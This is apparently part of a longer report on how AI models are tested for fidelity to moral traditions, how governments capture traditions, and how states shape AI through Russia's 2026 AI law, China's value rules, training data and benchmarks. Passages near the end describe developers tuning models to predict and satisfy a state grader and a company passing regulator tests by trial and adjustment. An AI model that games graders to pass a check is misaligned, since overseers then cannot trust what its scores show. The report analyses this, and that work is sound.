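Normalised fidelity works well where most competent adherents give the same answer, but on disputed questions it can reward the wrong model. Suppose 60 per cent of a large Confucian panel say that a son may stay silent about his father's theft of a sheep and 40 per cent say that he must report it. Two panellists chosen at random agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that always says "stay silent" agrees with 60 per cent of the panel, so it scores (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.52 − 0.50) = 5. A model that gives each answer as often as the panel does agrees 52 per cent of the time and scores 1. The first model appears five times as faithful because it ignores the minority.

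The majority answer is the wrong target because fidelity depends on what competent adherents would accept, and here they disagree. A model that presents the majority view as "the Confucian answer" misleads the user into thinking Confucians have settled the matter. A majority target is also unstable when a panel is almost evenly divided. If a few members leave and a 51–49 split reverses, the required answer changes even though the tradition has not.

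On such questions the test should compare the whole spread of answers. One measure, which Liu and colleagues use to compare models with survey respondents in China and the United States, is Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the share of the panel that gives an answer, q is the share of the model's replies that give it, and the sum covers all the answers. D is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. If the panel splits 60 to 40, D is 0.02 for a model that splits 50 to 50 and 0.56 for one that splits 95 to 5. D is infinite for a model that never gives the minority's answer, so testers usually add a small amount to every share.

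Models may start far from such a target. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models preferred truth to loyalty in about 93 per cent of dilemmas. A model that applied this preference to the stolen sheep would tell the son to stay silent only 7 times in 100, a divergence of 0.95. A model can also match the overall spread of answers and still under-represent a group. Liu and colleagues found that models under-represented younger people, so a tester should also compare the answers of each generation, sex and school of thought.

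Some of the spread may come from panellists who misread the case, so testers can ask them again some weeks later and have them explain their answers. A panellist who gives the same verdict twice for reasons that others recognise is expressing a position, while one who changes sides for no reason may have been guessing. The percentages depend on whom the testers invited, so a 60 to 40 split describes the panel, not Confucians in general. Knowing each serious position is more important for a model than reproducing the exact split.

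A model also should not answer individual users at random to match the spread of views. The son whose father stole a sheep needs to hear that Confucians disagree, what each side would tell him to do, and why. Testers can ask the model to describe the dispute and estimate how a panel would divide. Panellists on each side can then judge whether the model has stated their view as they would. If those who favour silence find their view described fairly but those who favour reporting find theirs caricatured, the model has learned only part of the tradition, even if its estimate of the split is correct.

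## How political movements take over a moral tradition

People learn a moral tradition from families, schools, temples and books, and rulers have long tried to control what those sources teach. In 1772 Warren Hastings, the British governor of Bengal, ordered courts to apply Hindu religious law to Hindus in matters such as marriage and inheritance. His judges could not read Sanskrit, so eleven Brahmin scholars compiled a digest, which appeared in English in 1776. Hindu custom had varied by region and caste, and much of it had never depended on a text. British courts gradually gave the texts, and the men who could read them, far more authority over ordinary Hindus than they had before.

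Governments and movements that take over a moral tradition usually follow some or all of these steps:

1. They select the parts of the tradition that suit their aims.
2. They codify those parts in a law, a curriculum or a list of values.
3. They claim sole authority to interpret the tradition.
4. They equate the tradition with the nation or the party, so that loyalty to one seems to require loyalty to the other.
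5. They call critics inside the tradition foreign, and so avoid answering them.

Selecting and codifying are ordinary. Anyone who writes a catechism does both, and Metz built his theory of Ubuntu on selected African moral judgements. The later steps come closer to political capture, because they put one group in control of interpretation and shut out adherents who disagree.

### Decolonial language in Hindu nationalism

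Hindutva aims to make India a Hindu nation, and V. D. Savarkar wrote its best-known statement in 1923. The Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a volunteer organisation founded in 1925, leads the family of groups that promote it. The allied Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has governed India under Narendra Modi since 2014.

Decolonial theory came from the academic left, mostly in Latin America. Its proponents argue that colonial hierarchies of power and knowledge outlast colonial rule, and they call this persistence "coloniality". One of them, Walter Mignolo, urged formerly colonised peoples to "de-link" from Western claims to universal knowledge. Lewis and Lall (2023) explain in *From decolonisation to authoritarianism* that he wanted more voices to be heard and did not want to end exchange with the West.

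J. Sai Deepak, a former engineer who practises law at India's Supreme Court, has done the most to join the two. In *India That Is Bharat* (2021), he traces toleration, secularism and humanism to Christian political theology and calls decoloniality a "civilisational imperative" for Bharat, the Hindi name for India. He also describes a "Middle Eastern coloniality" that preceded the European kind. According to *Islamic Liberation Theology and Decolonial Studies* (2023), a hostile but detailed reading of the book, Deepak dates this earlier coloniality from the eighth century. He believes it aimed to annihilate Indian civilisation, whereas Europeans tried to co-opt that civilisation. He also believes Middle Eastern coloniality continues in places such as Kashmir and Kerala. He wants India to see itself as a civilisation held together by reverence for its land, in which Hindus, Buddhists and Jains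 share a "Dharmic" unity.

The argument starts from a real grievance. In 1835 the British official Thomas Macaulay proposed educating a class of people to be Indian in blood and English in taste and morals. In *English, Colonialism, and Indian identity*, Pillai (2025) reports that Modi recently blamed Macaulay for a "sense of inferiority" about everything Indian. British officials did expect English teaching to make Indians respect Britain, though Pillai notes that they overlooked Indians' own reasons for learning it. A critic of Deepak in ThePrint accepts that colonial categories such as caste and tribe shaped the institutions of independent India, and objects only that this is no longer a new point.

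Deepak draws selectively on Ambedkar, relying on his criticism of Islam but setting aside his attack on caste. *Islamic Liberation Theology and Decolonial Studies* reports that Deepak accepts Ambedkar's experience of caste but not his scholarship on it, and treats caste as a colonial construction. The scriptures that Ambedkar blamed are much older than British rule, though British censuses did harden caste divisions. Leaving out Ambedkar's argument removes a serious obstacle to the claim that Hindus were once united.

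Supporters openly welcome codification. The *Open* article *J Sai Deepak's book heralds the ripening of the Indic civilisational discourse* places the book in a long line of Indian movements that set down their ideas once they had matured. The government has more powerful means, including a 2020 education policy that promotes "Indian Knowledge Systems". In *The hopeless quest for a pure incorruptible knowledge* (2025), Nivedita Menon describes a sample ethics course for commerce students that draws on the Vedas, the epics and other ancient works, many of which Varshney also uses. Menon objects that the course presents one Brahminical tradition as "Indian" and ignores what India's many other communities have known and practised.

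No one has the authority to interpret Hinduism for all Hindus, so control over its interpretation has come mainly through institutions that teach history and culture. Lewis and Lall report that since 2014 the RSS has influenced the choice of university vice-chancellors and heads of research institutes. Y. Sudershan Rao, whom the government appointed to head the Indian Council of Historical Research, argued that "Every nation has the right to write its own history from its own perspective". His argument does not settle who speaks for the nation. The control is incomplete, because the central ministry makes appointments at central universities but not at state-run ones.

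In January 2024, Modi inaugurated a temple to Ram at Ayodhya, where a crowd had destroyed a mosque in 1992. He equated the tradition with the nation by describing Ram as the faith, the idea and the law of India. Muslims and Christians cannot accept that description of their country, and neither can a Hindu who agrees with Ambedkar about Ram's killing of Śambūka.

The same reasoning makes Hindu critics look foreign. Annapurna Menon (2022) notes in *Debunking Hindutva Appropriation of Decolonial Thought* that Deepak regards Hindus who criticise Hinduism as "self-hating" and still internally colonised. An admirer of his, writing for Brhat, describes decolonisation as fundamentally psychological, with someone who has noticed colonisation once going on to see it everywhere. This makes Deepak's claim very hard to dispute, because a Hindu who denies being colonised seems to confirm it.

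The state can also punish people it considers disloyal. In 2016 police arrested the president of the students' union at Jawaharlal Nehru University for sedition, over slogans they called "anti-national". In a later case against Sharjeel Imam, a Muslim doctoral student, the Delhi police claimed that he had been radicalised by a one-sided selection of books, mainly by Western authors, which he had read for a thesis on attacks on Muslims.

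Deepak is a private citizen, and persuading people with a book is influence rather than capture. The appointments, the curriculum and the prosecutions come much closer to capture. Winning an election gives a party authority to govern but not to decide what dharma means, even if, as BJP supporters can reply, voters have repeatedly chosen this government. Dissent also continues. When the government replaced the colonial criminal codes with new ones under Sanskritised Hindi names, M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, called it recolonisation in the name of decolonisation.

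### Misuse, a faulty theory or interference from outside

Annapurna Menon argues that Hindu nationalists misappropriate decolonial thought. In the Americas, colonisers tried to eradicate indigenous peoples, who look to their own history to survive. British rule in India instead relied on domination and manufactured consent. South Asia also has many histories, and returning to only one harms everyone who does not identify with it. Menon adds that Deepak repeats the colonial division between Hindus and Muslims, largely ignores indigenous feminists and blames the British for caste. She thinks the movement likes decolonial language because it justifies hostility to Muslims, appeals to Western audiences and helps the movement dismiss critics as "Hinduphobic". Mignolo endorsed Deepak's book, then withdrew the endorsement after South Asian scholars protested.

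Menon's criticism is strongest on caste and less convincing as a claim about the purpose of decolonial theory. In a passage she quotes, Deepak maintains that "decolonised indigenous societies", not "scholars of decoloniality", should decide what replaces coloniality. He accepts that the result may be "an ethnic or religious identification project". To call this a misuse, Menon has to hold that the theory's correct purpose is to end every form of oppression, and that its scholars have the authority to say so. She also admits that the theory usually leaves out caste and has neglected feminist scholarship, gaps that made it easier for Deepak to use.

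In *India's Conservative Revolution*, Meera Nanda (2025) blames the theory itself and the older postcolonial criticism of Edward Said and his successors. She begins with a speech that Rakesh Sinha, an RSS member who sat in India's upper house, gave at a 2017 conference on decolonising the Indian mind. Sinha praised the postcolonial historian Dipesh Chakrabarty for doing the nationalists' work by showing that Europe was a mere province. He told his audience to learn from such scholars despite their Marxist sympathies, as Ram had sought wisdom from the demon king Ravana. He said he wanted to install a Hindu account of history in the West to save the West from itself.

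Nanda thinks decades of attacks on secular reason as "Eurocentric" left Indian intellectuals unable to criticise Hindu tradition. One tool she identifies is "strategic essentialism", Gayatri Spivak's term for using a sweeping claim about a group when it helps in a political fight. She argues that Hindu nationalists apply it to colonial scholarship, which they accept when it flatters India and reject as a colonial invention when it concerns caste or patriarchy.

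She concedes that no postcolonial thinker has approved of the movement's hostility to Muslims. She also traces Hindu nationalism to the late nineteenth century, and Savarkar wrote more than fifty years before Said published *Orientalism* in 1978. Postcolonial theory therefore cannot have created the movement, though it may have made the movement's arguments more respectable.

Nivedita Menon replies that any body of thought can be used this way. The United States contrasted its women soldiers with veiled Iraqi women while bombing Iraq, and Stalin and Pol Pot claimed to be Marxists. Hindu nationalists have appropriated Ambedkar too, yet nobody proposes giving up his ideas. She is right that misuse doesn't refute a theory, but Nanda's criticism holds on the narrower point that some ideas may be easier to misuse than others. If an argument is judged by whether the speaker has a colonised mind,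 a government can discredit critics without addressing what they said.

Kira Huju, a scholar of international relations, argues in The Wire that when academics in Europe or North America try to control what Indians do with decolonial arguments, they seem to be reasserting the dominance that the arguments were meant to end. People in formerly colonised countries must be free to make choices that others do not regard as liberating, and only such choices test that freedom. Decolonial theorists also cannot object to nationalism as such, because it won independence for much of the world.

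Huju calls Deepak and politicians like him "postcolonial populists" and argues that exclusion and repression make a mockery of emancipation. She doesn't conclude that outsiders should stay silent, and she criticises the progressive habit of deferring to whoever speaks from within a group. If only members can say what is true about their community, nobody can say that the community has been wrong, and members who disagree find it harder to get support.

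Much of the opposition is Indian. Aditya Nigam (2025) observes that since the late nineteenth century, leaders of the castes once called untouchable have found the modern language of equality and rights liberating. A theory that treats this language as foreign also treats these leaders as foreigners. Huju's warning is a good reason for outsiders not to decide what Hinduism teaches, but it doesn't justify ignoring an arrest or a biased appointment, which anyone can investigate without taking a position on dharma.

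### Asian values, Ubuntu and gotong royong

In the early 1990s several Asian leaders, including Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia, argued that Asians value order, family and community more than individual liberty. These leaders resented Western governments' lectures on human rights. Singapore codified a version of this outlook in a 1991 white paper as five "shared values", including "Nation before community and society above self" and "Consensus, not conflict". The list included no rule for who decides when a consensus exists.

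The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that no set of values distinguished all Asians, about 60 per cent of the world's people, from everyone else. Confucius had advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. The Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar had defended religious tolerance, Akbar while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Sen acknowledged that Asia also had authoritarian thinkers, such as the ancient Indian strategist Kautilya, but so did Europe, where Plato and Augustine put great weight on order. He also noted that the people whose rights were in dispute were themselves Asian.

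Sen also chose examples that suited his argument, but he used them to refute a generalisation, which takes only a few good counterexamples. He did not claim that Ashoka represented Asia. Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean dissident who later became president, had answered Lee in 1994 by citing Mencius's teaching that people may overthrow a ruler who governs badly. It is awkward for a government to call a critic foreign when he cites the same classics it does.

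In South Africa, ubuntu became part of a more hopeful national project. The interim constitution of 1993 included the phrase "a need for ubuntu but not for victimisation" in a passage on moving past apartheid. In *The End of Ubuntu* (2013), the philosophers Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi called the promotion of ubuntu an elitist project of the new black leadership. They compared it to earlier "narratives of return", in which African leaders promised to restore a precolonial way of life, and argued that the ethic belonged to small, close-knit communities that had largely disappeared. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania had made such a promise, basing his socialism on *ujamaa*, or familyhood. In the 1970s his government moved millions of people into planned villages, many of them by force.

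Metz replied in *Just the Beginning for Ubuntu* (2014) that politicians' misuse of an ethic does not show that the ethic is wrong, and that Ubuntu can guide modern societies. Both points are sound, but they concern his philosophical theory. Matolino and Kwindingwi were also writing about a public slogan that no philosopher controls. Even so, South Africa's case does not amount to political capture. The two critics attacked Ubuntu in the country's main philosophy journal, and other South Africans were free to interpret it differently. In 1995 several Constitutional Court judges cited Ubuntu when the court abolished the death penalty, although many citizens wanted to keep the penalty.

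The Indonesian phrase *gotong royong* means roughly "mutual help", as when neighbours build a house together. The anthropologist John Bowen showed in *On the Political Construction of Tradition* (1986) that it covers three different practices. Villagers may exchange equal amounts of labour, help one another without keeping count, or work because someone in authority requires it. Calling all three *gotong royong* makes compulsory labour sound like neighbourly help.

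Two very different Indonesian governments made political use of gotong royong, or mutual cooperation. Sukarno, the first president and a nationalist with left-wing sympathies, said in 1945 that he could reduce the state's founding principles to gotong royong. In 1960 he dissolved the elected parliament and named its appointed replacement after the term. Suharto, the anti-communist general who replaced him, used the same term to get villagers to work on development projects. A villager who refused to work on a road could then seem selfish to the neighbours as well as disobedient to the state.

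### India and Russia compared

Similar methods work in countries with different religions and histories. Lewis and Lall reviewed a decade of higher education in India and Russia. Although India was a colony and Russia was an empire that conquered its neighbours, Russian nationalists also present their country as a victim of Western domination. They draw on Orthodox Christianity and on Eurasianism, a school of thought in which Russia is a civilisation of its own, neither European nor Asian.

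Russia went further in codifying its version. Its 2021 national security strategy lists "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, a strong family, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The list also includes human rights and freedoms, so its wording matters less than who applies it. Lewis and Lall describe how the government gained control of the universities that might have offered other interpretations. From 2006 a state commission had to approve candidates for rector at universities that received certain funds, and direct appointment later became normal. In 2021 President Vladimir Putin set up a commission on historical education that included the security services. In 2022 the Russian Union of Rectors published a letter supporting the invasion of Ukraine.

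Lewis and Lall found that the Russian and Indian governments had reduced Mignolo's idea of "de-linking" to hostility towards the West, then used it against their own minorities and critics. Russian universities dismissed academics for promoting an "un-Russian" tolerance of homosexuality, and Indian politicians called dissenters "anti-national". Each government replaced the Western account with a single national one, whereas Mignolo had hoped for many centres of knowledge.

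The comparison shows that the steps do not depend on a particular religion or a colonial past. It cannot show how common they are, because Lewis and Lall chose two nationalist governments that had already taken them. It also does not show that only the right uses such methods. Nyerere was a socialist, and so were the rulers of the Soviet Union, who made the party the only interpreter of Marx and accused Marxist critics of serving foreign powers.

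### What makes a tradition easier to take over

A moral tradition is easier to take over when its terms are vague, and Indonesia's gotong royong (mutual cooperation) is the clearest example. "Harmony" and "consensus" are nearly as useful to a government, because it is hard to prove that the government has misapplied them. But critics can use vague terms too. South African judges interpreted Ubuntu as forbidding executions, and Kim Dae-jung argued that the Confucian tradition, which others used to justify obedience, includes a right to rebel.

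Traditions without an agreed interpreter seem vulnerable because a government can take on that role. It could do this with gotong royong, and the BJP has gone some way towards doing it with Hindu culture. But the lack of a central authority also leaves rivals free to disagree. When a tradition has a single interpreter, a government only has to win over that one authority, so the risk probably depends on whether it can. Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, supported the invasion of Ukraine and required priests to read a prayer for victory. In 2023 a church court defrocked Ioann Koval, a Moscow priest who had prayed for "peace" instead. The Chinese government, by contrast, had no control over the pope. In 1957 it backed a separate association for Catholics, which many of them refused to join.

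Deference to authority only partly explains why political movements can take over a moral tradition. Lee could appeal to Confucian respect for superiors, but Confucianism also includes a duty to remonstrate with them, and Confucian-influenced South Korea and Taiwan were already democracies or becoming democracies when he made his argument. Governments and movements have also used ideas that don't depend on deference, such as gotong royong, an ideal of help among neighbours, and decolonial theory, which attacks established authority.

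All these cases come from traditions that someone tried to take over. We cannot tell how much any of these features raises the risk without comparing them with similar traditions that politicians left alone or tried to use and failed. The Indian and Russian cases suggest that control of schools, courts and police matters more than anything in a tradition's content.

Universal human rights are also open to political capture. In November 2001 Laura Bush, the wife of the American president, said the war in Afghanistan was also a fight for the rights and dignity of women. The Taliban's oppression of women was real. In February 2022 Putin said he was invading Ukraine to protect people from genocide, but the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for that claim. Both governments appealed to a universal standard that they ignored elsewhere.

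Human rights are set out in treaties that people can quote against their own governments. In 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents founded Charter 77, a movement that asked the communist government to respect the human rights covenants it had ratified. The party newspaper accused them of working for anti-communist and Zionist centres. The covenants made it harder for the government to deny what it had promised, but it still imprisoned the playwright Václav Havel and other Charter signatories.

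## Where political control enters an AI system

The governments in the last section took over traditions through universities, courts and appointments. AI adds six more steps at which a government, company or movement can intervene: naming the values, choosing the texts and data, choosing the judges, writing the benchmark, certifying the model and controlling its updates. Some of these decisions leave a public record, but others change only a line in a file that outsiders never see.

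### Russia's law of July 2026

A single Russian law touches nearly all six. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin signed it and that it appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July 2026 as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. It regulates large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. An earlier version would have covered the whole AI market, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026).

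The law creates two kinds of status for models, sovereign and national. A Russian company must develop a sovereign model itself at every stage and be able to reproduce it from scratch. A national model may include foreign components, even another company's model, if they have open licences and the Russian developer controls the model's essential characteristics. In both cases, the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must control the developer. The data centres must be in Russia and Russian-owned, and the model must pass a check that it complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

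Only developers who want one of these statuses need the check. An official at the Ministry of Digital Development told the business daily Vedomosti in August 2026 that others can still offer a chatbot to the public without it. Either status brings state support, access to government data and an advantage in public procurement. The government can also reserve some uses for sovereign and national models, and the industry organisation Digital Economy has named education and public services as the first areas for introducing them. If the government reserved education, schools could choose only models that had passed the check, although it would remain optional for developers.

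The law takes effect in stages, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The general provisions came into force on 1 September 2026, and the obligations for developers of sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector, models already in use there on 1 March 2027 can stay until 1 September 2032, provided their data remains in Russia. When the law passed, the authorities had not set penalties for breaking it.

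The by-laws that will determine how the check works were still drafts at the end of November 2026. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* describes the main one. The ministry published it for comment on 27 November and hopes to bring it into force on 1 March 2027.

### Naming the values

The values come from Decree 809, which Putin signed in November 2022. The European Audiovisual Observatory counts seventeen, including mercy, justice and historical memory. They largely repeat the list in the 2021 security strategy, and the AI law includes them among its principles. By its own terms, the decree is a strategic planning document on national security, so the values are state policy rather than the teaching of a church or the result of a survey.

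Russians value some items on the list more than others. Teaching slides from Ivanovo State University cite a July 2025 survey of 1,600 people by the state pollster VTsIOM. A strong family was among the most important values for 68 per cent of respondents, historical memory for 33 per cent and collectivism for 8 per cent. A model that gave every item the same weight would not reflect public opinion. The list also has no rule for deciding which item prevails when two conflict.

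In remarks reported by the independent Russian channel TV Rain, Putin defended the policy by arguing that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly suggests them to its users, so Russia has to control how its own models behave. The worry is reasonable. Commercial models do lean towards secular and individualist answers, as earlier sections described, and a Russian parent may not want a school chatbot that treats those answers as the default. A sympathetic column in Vedomosti points out that Kazakhstan's president has also called for AI to respect his country's heritage. These points support having models with different values, but they do not show that the president's office should decide what those values are for Orthodox Christians, Muslims, Buddhists and atheists alike.

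China's list is older and applies more widely. The Communist Party adopted twelve "core socialist values" in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, patriotism and honesty. Since August 2023, Article 4 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI has required anyone providing these services to the public to uphold those values. It also bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Chinese companies must follow these rules to offer the public a chatbot, whereas Russian developers can choose not to seek status.

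Of the six points, naming the values leaves the clearest record, because both governments published signed, dated lists. But the lists alone do little to settle what the values mean. Russia already uses Decree 809 to refuse or revoke the certificates that films need for distribution, under a law that does not define "traditional values", as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Officials therefore interpret the values separately for each film.

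### Choosing the texts and data

Developers in Russia who gain status will get access to government data, except personal information and secrets. They can also ask agencies for data not yet in any catalogue, according to the technology site CNews. The law lets them train on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained a copy legally or the work is freely accessible.

Both measures could make Russian models better at Russian, and a developer who relied on foreign text would have good reason to want them. They also give agencies influence over what the models learn. An archive that released official histories but withheld police files on victims of Stalin would influence a model's account of the 1930s without anyone instructing the developer. A catalogue of released material would not normally show what agencies had declined to release.

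State-backed researchers in China have published training data that openly promotes particular values. The Shanghai AI Laboratory created WanJuan, a large collection of texts on subjects including history, law and current events. The laboratory designed it to fit "mainstream Chinese values", according to Christian Daily International's *China's propaganda is already shaping what AI tells the world*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*. WanJuan is also available in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, so a developer in Vietnam who needed more Vietnamese text could adopt those values along with it.

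The Chinese Values Corpus (CVC), which Chinese researchers released in June 2025, is more explicit. The researchers wanted an alternative to value tests built on Western categories. They arranged Chinese values into three dimensions, twelve core values and fifty derived ones, wrote more than 250,000 rules under them, and used the rules to generate moral dilemmas. On six sensitive topics, such as surrogacy and suicide, seven leading language models chose the options based on the corpus in more than 70.5 per cent of cases. Five Chinese annotators agreed with the corpus 87.5 per cent of the time.

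The three dimensions and twelve values match the structure of the party's official list, which also has three levels, for the nation, society and the individual. The researchers present the result as Chinese values in general. Five annotators are too few to support that claim, and their agreement about suicide is weak evidence of what Chinese people think about patriotism or democracy. The corpus may still be useful for studying how models rank conflicting values, and the researchers may have used the official list because Chinese readers know it. But a foreign developer who trained a "Chinese" model on these rules would be using the party's categories, and could easily mistake them for a description of a whole culture. Confucian scholars who read the classics differently, Chinese Christians and Tibetan Buddhists would have had no part in defining those categories.

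### State media in the training data

States can also influence models through text they published for human readers. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Brandon Stewart, a sociologist at Princeton University, and colleagues found large amounts of material from Chinese state media in open collections of Chinese training text. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from that material, which suggests their developers had trained on it too.

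Those findings do not show that the material changed any answers, so the researchers further trained an open-weight model on state media. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable. They also asked commercial models the same political questions, such as whether China is an autocracy and whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, in Chinese and English. Christian Daily International reports that ChatGPT and Claude answered significantly more favourably in Chinese.

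The difference between languages could also arise because Chinese speakers hold different views of their government and a model trained on their writing picks those views up. The extra training is better evidence, because it shows that state media can produce such a shift. It can't show how much of the difference in ChatGPT or Claude comes from state media, since the companies do not publish their training data. The tests in 38 languages found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom.

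The direction of the bias would be hard for a user to notice. Stewart observes that AI separates a message from its messenger. Readers of the *People's Daily* know that the party publishes it, but a chatbot's answer about Xi comes with no such label.

Criticism of China's government may be scarce in Chinese-language data partly because censors remove it. A developer with no political aim who collected everything on the Chinese web would therefore still collect data shaped by political decisions. China plans to become a leading exporter of data by 2028, which some analysts interviewed by the *New York Times* see as a deliberate attempt to spread the party's narratives through other countries' models. Beijing complains that models trained mostly on English text favour Western positions on human rights and Taiwan. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology reached a similar conclusion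 after testing ChatGPT in 2023. Both complaints can be true, because the same model can lean in opposite directions in English and Chinese.

### Choosing the judges

In August 2026, Russian companies and officials seemed to have agreed on how to test models, according to people in the industry and the ministry who spoke to Vedomosti. Under the plan they described, a developer would first test its own model, and one of several accredited laboratories would then review the results and check some of them. The November draft instead names a single tester, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and the federal budget will pay for its work.

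The ministry calls the institute an independent laboratory. It is independent of the developers whose models it will examine, but not of the government, which wrote the list, pays for the tests and decides on status. Its experience with complex software qualifies it to check whether a model's filters can withstand an attack, but it is not obviously qualified to say what mercy or historical memory requires. Neither TV Rain nor Kommersant describes any role for clergy, historians or members of Russia's minority peoples.

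The institute will compare a model's answers with reference data, partly by using specialised neural networks as graders. The people who write the reference answers and train the graders will have more influence over the outcome than the officials who sign the certificate. For example, a grader trained mostly on patriotic essays could mark down a respectful answer about a conscientious objector, even though nobody had written a rule against such answers.

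Developers would adapt their models to such a grader. They could train a reward model to predict its scores and then train their models against it, which could turn a slight preference in the grader into nearly the same answer from every model that passed.

In China, companies test their own models before the regulator does. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China had companies' models answer many questions, often on political topics. An employee of one company said that it failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, consulted its peers and passed after months of guessing and adjusting. A company in that position has a strong reason to be more cautious than the rules require. It will keep few records of why it made each change, because the regulator gave it no clear explanation to record.

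### Writing the benchmark

A benchmark turns a value into test questions and scores. In August, Russian officials planned to develop benchmarks with industry. They do not plan to write a document explaining what each value in Decree 809 means. Alexey Borshchov, who designs AI projects at the company Avandoc, told Vedomosti that companies were unlikely to be able to agree on what traditional values mean, because terms such as justice, civic duty and historical memory don't translate into technical specifications. He thought they could agree only on procedure, such as a common set of provocative requests and a common report format.

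Historical memory shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose a pupil is preparing a class talk about her great-grandfather, whom Stalin's secret police shot in 1938 on a false charge. Her teacher asks her to leave out the execution, because the class is celebrating what that generation achieved. Two testers could write these questions about her:

| Question | Answer that earns the mark |
|---|---|
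| Does respect for historical memory support the pupil's wish to tell the class how he died? | Yes. The country should remember the people it killed unjustly, and the family has a right to tell the truth about him. |
| Does respect for historical memory support the teacher's request to leave the execution out? | Yes. Memory should bind the generations together, and the talk should make pupils proud of their ancestors. |

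A model that consistently sides with the pupil passes only the first question, and one that consistently sides with the teacher passes only the second. Either question could appear in a benchmark for Decree 809, and Ivanovo State University's slides would support both, since they describe historical memory as continuity between generations and as preserving the truth.

The Russian state has also acted on both readings. In 2017 Putin opened the Wall of Grief, a monument in Moscow to the victims of political repression, and said that this terrible past must not be erased from national memory. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial, the organisation best known for documenting those victims, after a prosecutor accused it of creating a false image of the Soviet Union as a terrorist state. Someone could control what certified models say about Stalin without changing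 the decree, by choosing the second question over the first.

According to TV Rain, the test tasks must be updated and published, but no more than once a year. This creates a public record, which is better than keeping the test secret. But if the institute published questions like those above without the reference answers, readers would often be unable to tell which answer earned the mark. They would also need to know how the graders treat an answer that explains both sides. Dmitry Ivankov of the software company SKB Kontur asked how many tests there will be, which answers count as acceptable and how the marking will deal with ambiguity.

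China specifies its tests more precisely. A technical document of February 2024 sets out how providers should assess their models, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of eight risks classed as violations of core socialist values, along with questions on other risks. The provider then tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

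That rule alone would be fairly loose. Eight risks with 50 questions each make 400 questions, a fifth of the smallest permitted bank, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could fail 100 of those and still reach 90 per cent if it got everything else right. But the document adds two tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. The developer has to train it to discuss some political subjects acceptably and decline others.

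The thresholds are public. The questions are not, because each company writes its own bank, and officials can ask others.

### A benchmark written by one side

Private groups also write benchmarks for the values they want to promote. Gloo, an American technology company that sells AI tools and other services to churches, published the Flourishing AI Benchmark: Christian Single-Turn. It grades answers on seven dimensions of human flourishing, including faith, character and relationships. Gloo's researchers graded 20 leading models by pluralistic criteria and again by Christian ones. Scores were about 17 points lower on average under the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower for faith and spirituality. The researchers concluded that the models default to what they call procedural secularism.

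A fall like this was likely because the companies that built the models had not trained them to reason as Christians, and many users would object if they had. The result shows that an answer can satisfy a pluralistic grader and still omit what a Christian would consider most important, such as prayer in a crisis. It cannot show that the models are defective. Gloo also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since churches that distrust general models are its potential customers.

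Gloo put its name and the word "Christian" on its benchmark, and any other Christian group can publish a rival, so writing the benchmark did not amount to capturing Christianity. Capture would become a risk if app stores, schools or churches began to treat one company's score as the definition of a Christian answer. Catholics, Baptists and Orthodox Christians disagree about authority, salvation and contraception, and a company that reduced their views to a single score would have to choose between them or leave those questions out. The same risk would arise if a secular campaign group wrote a test of "fairness" and persuaded buyers to accept its score as neutral.

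### Certifying the model

Once the institute has tested a model, Russia's draft rules give several other bodies a say:

1. The institute issues an expert opinion on whether the model complies with the law and traditional values. Without a favourable opinion the developer can't obtain status.
2. The developer applies to the Ministry of Digital Development, which checks the documents.
3. The ministry sends the application to the security agencies for their agreement.
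4. The government's commission on digital development takes the final decision, on a proposal from its subcommittee on AI.
5. The ministry enters approved models in a public register.

This is clearer than the plan in August, when one of Vedomosti's sources at the ministry said that the ministry would make the final decision. It also means that a model could satisfy the testers and still fail to get status. The register will show which models succeeded, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that it will list those that failed or what the security agencies objected to. An outsider might therefore find no evidence of whether officials had rejected a model for its answers about the war in Ukraine.

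Developers must also give the state descriptions of the model's architecture, components and training, and show that they have enough computing power. During testing, they must let the institute send the model unlimited requests on any subject. Testers need broad access to find hidden faults, and developers could easily fool a laboratory that was limited to approved questions.

The ministry estimates that compliance will cost developers 498 million roubles over six years, including challenges to results they think are wrong. It counts 1,490 developers who might be affected, which comes to about 334,000 roubles each. This average means little, because the 1,490 include every owner of registered Russian software with AI features, and few of them train foundation models. The hardware requirement is probably a much higher barrier. Each computing cluster used for a national model must reach at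 least 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second), and each one used for a sovereign model must reach at least 4. A religious community or regional university that wanted to train its own "traditional" model would have little chance of meeting this requirement. A few large companies could therefore become the only certified interpreters of the list, even though the test itself is cheap.

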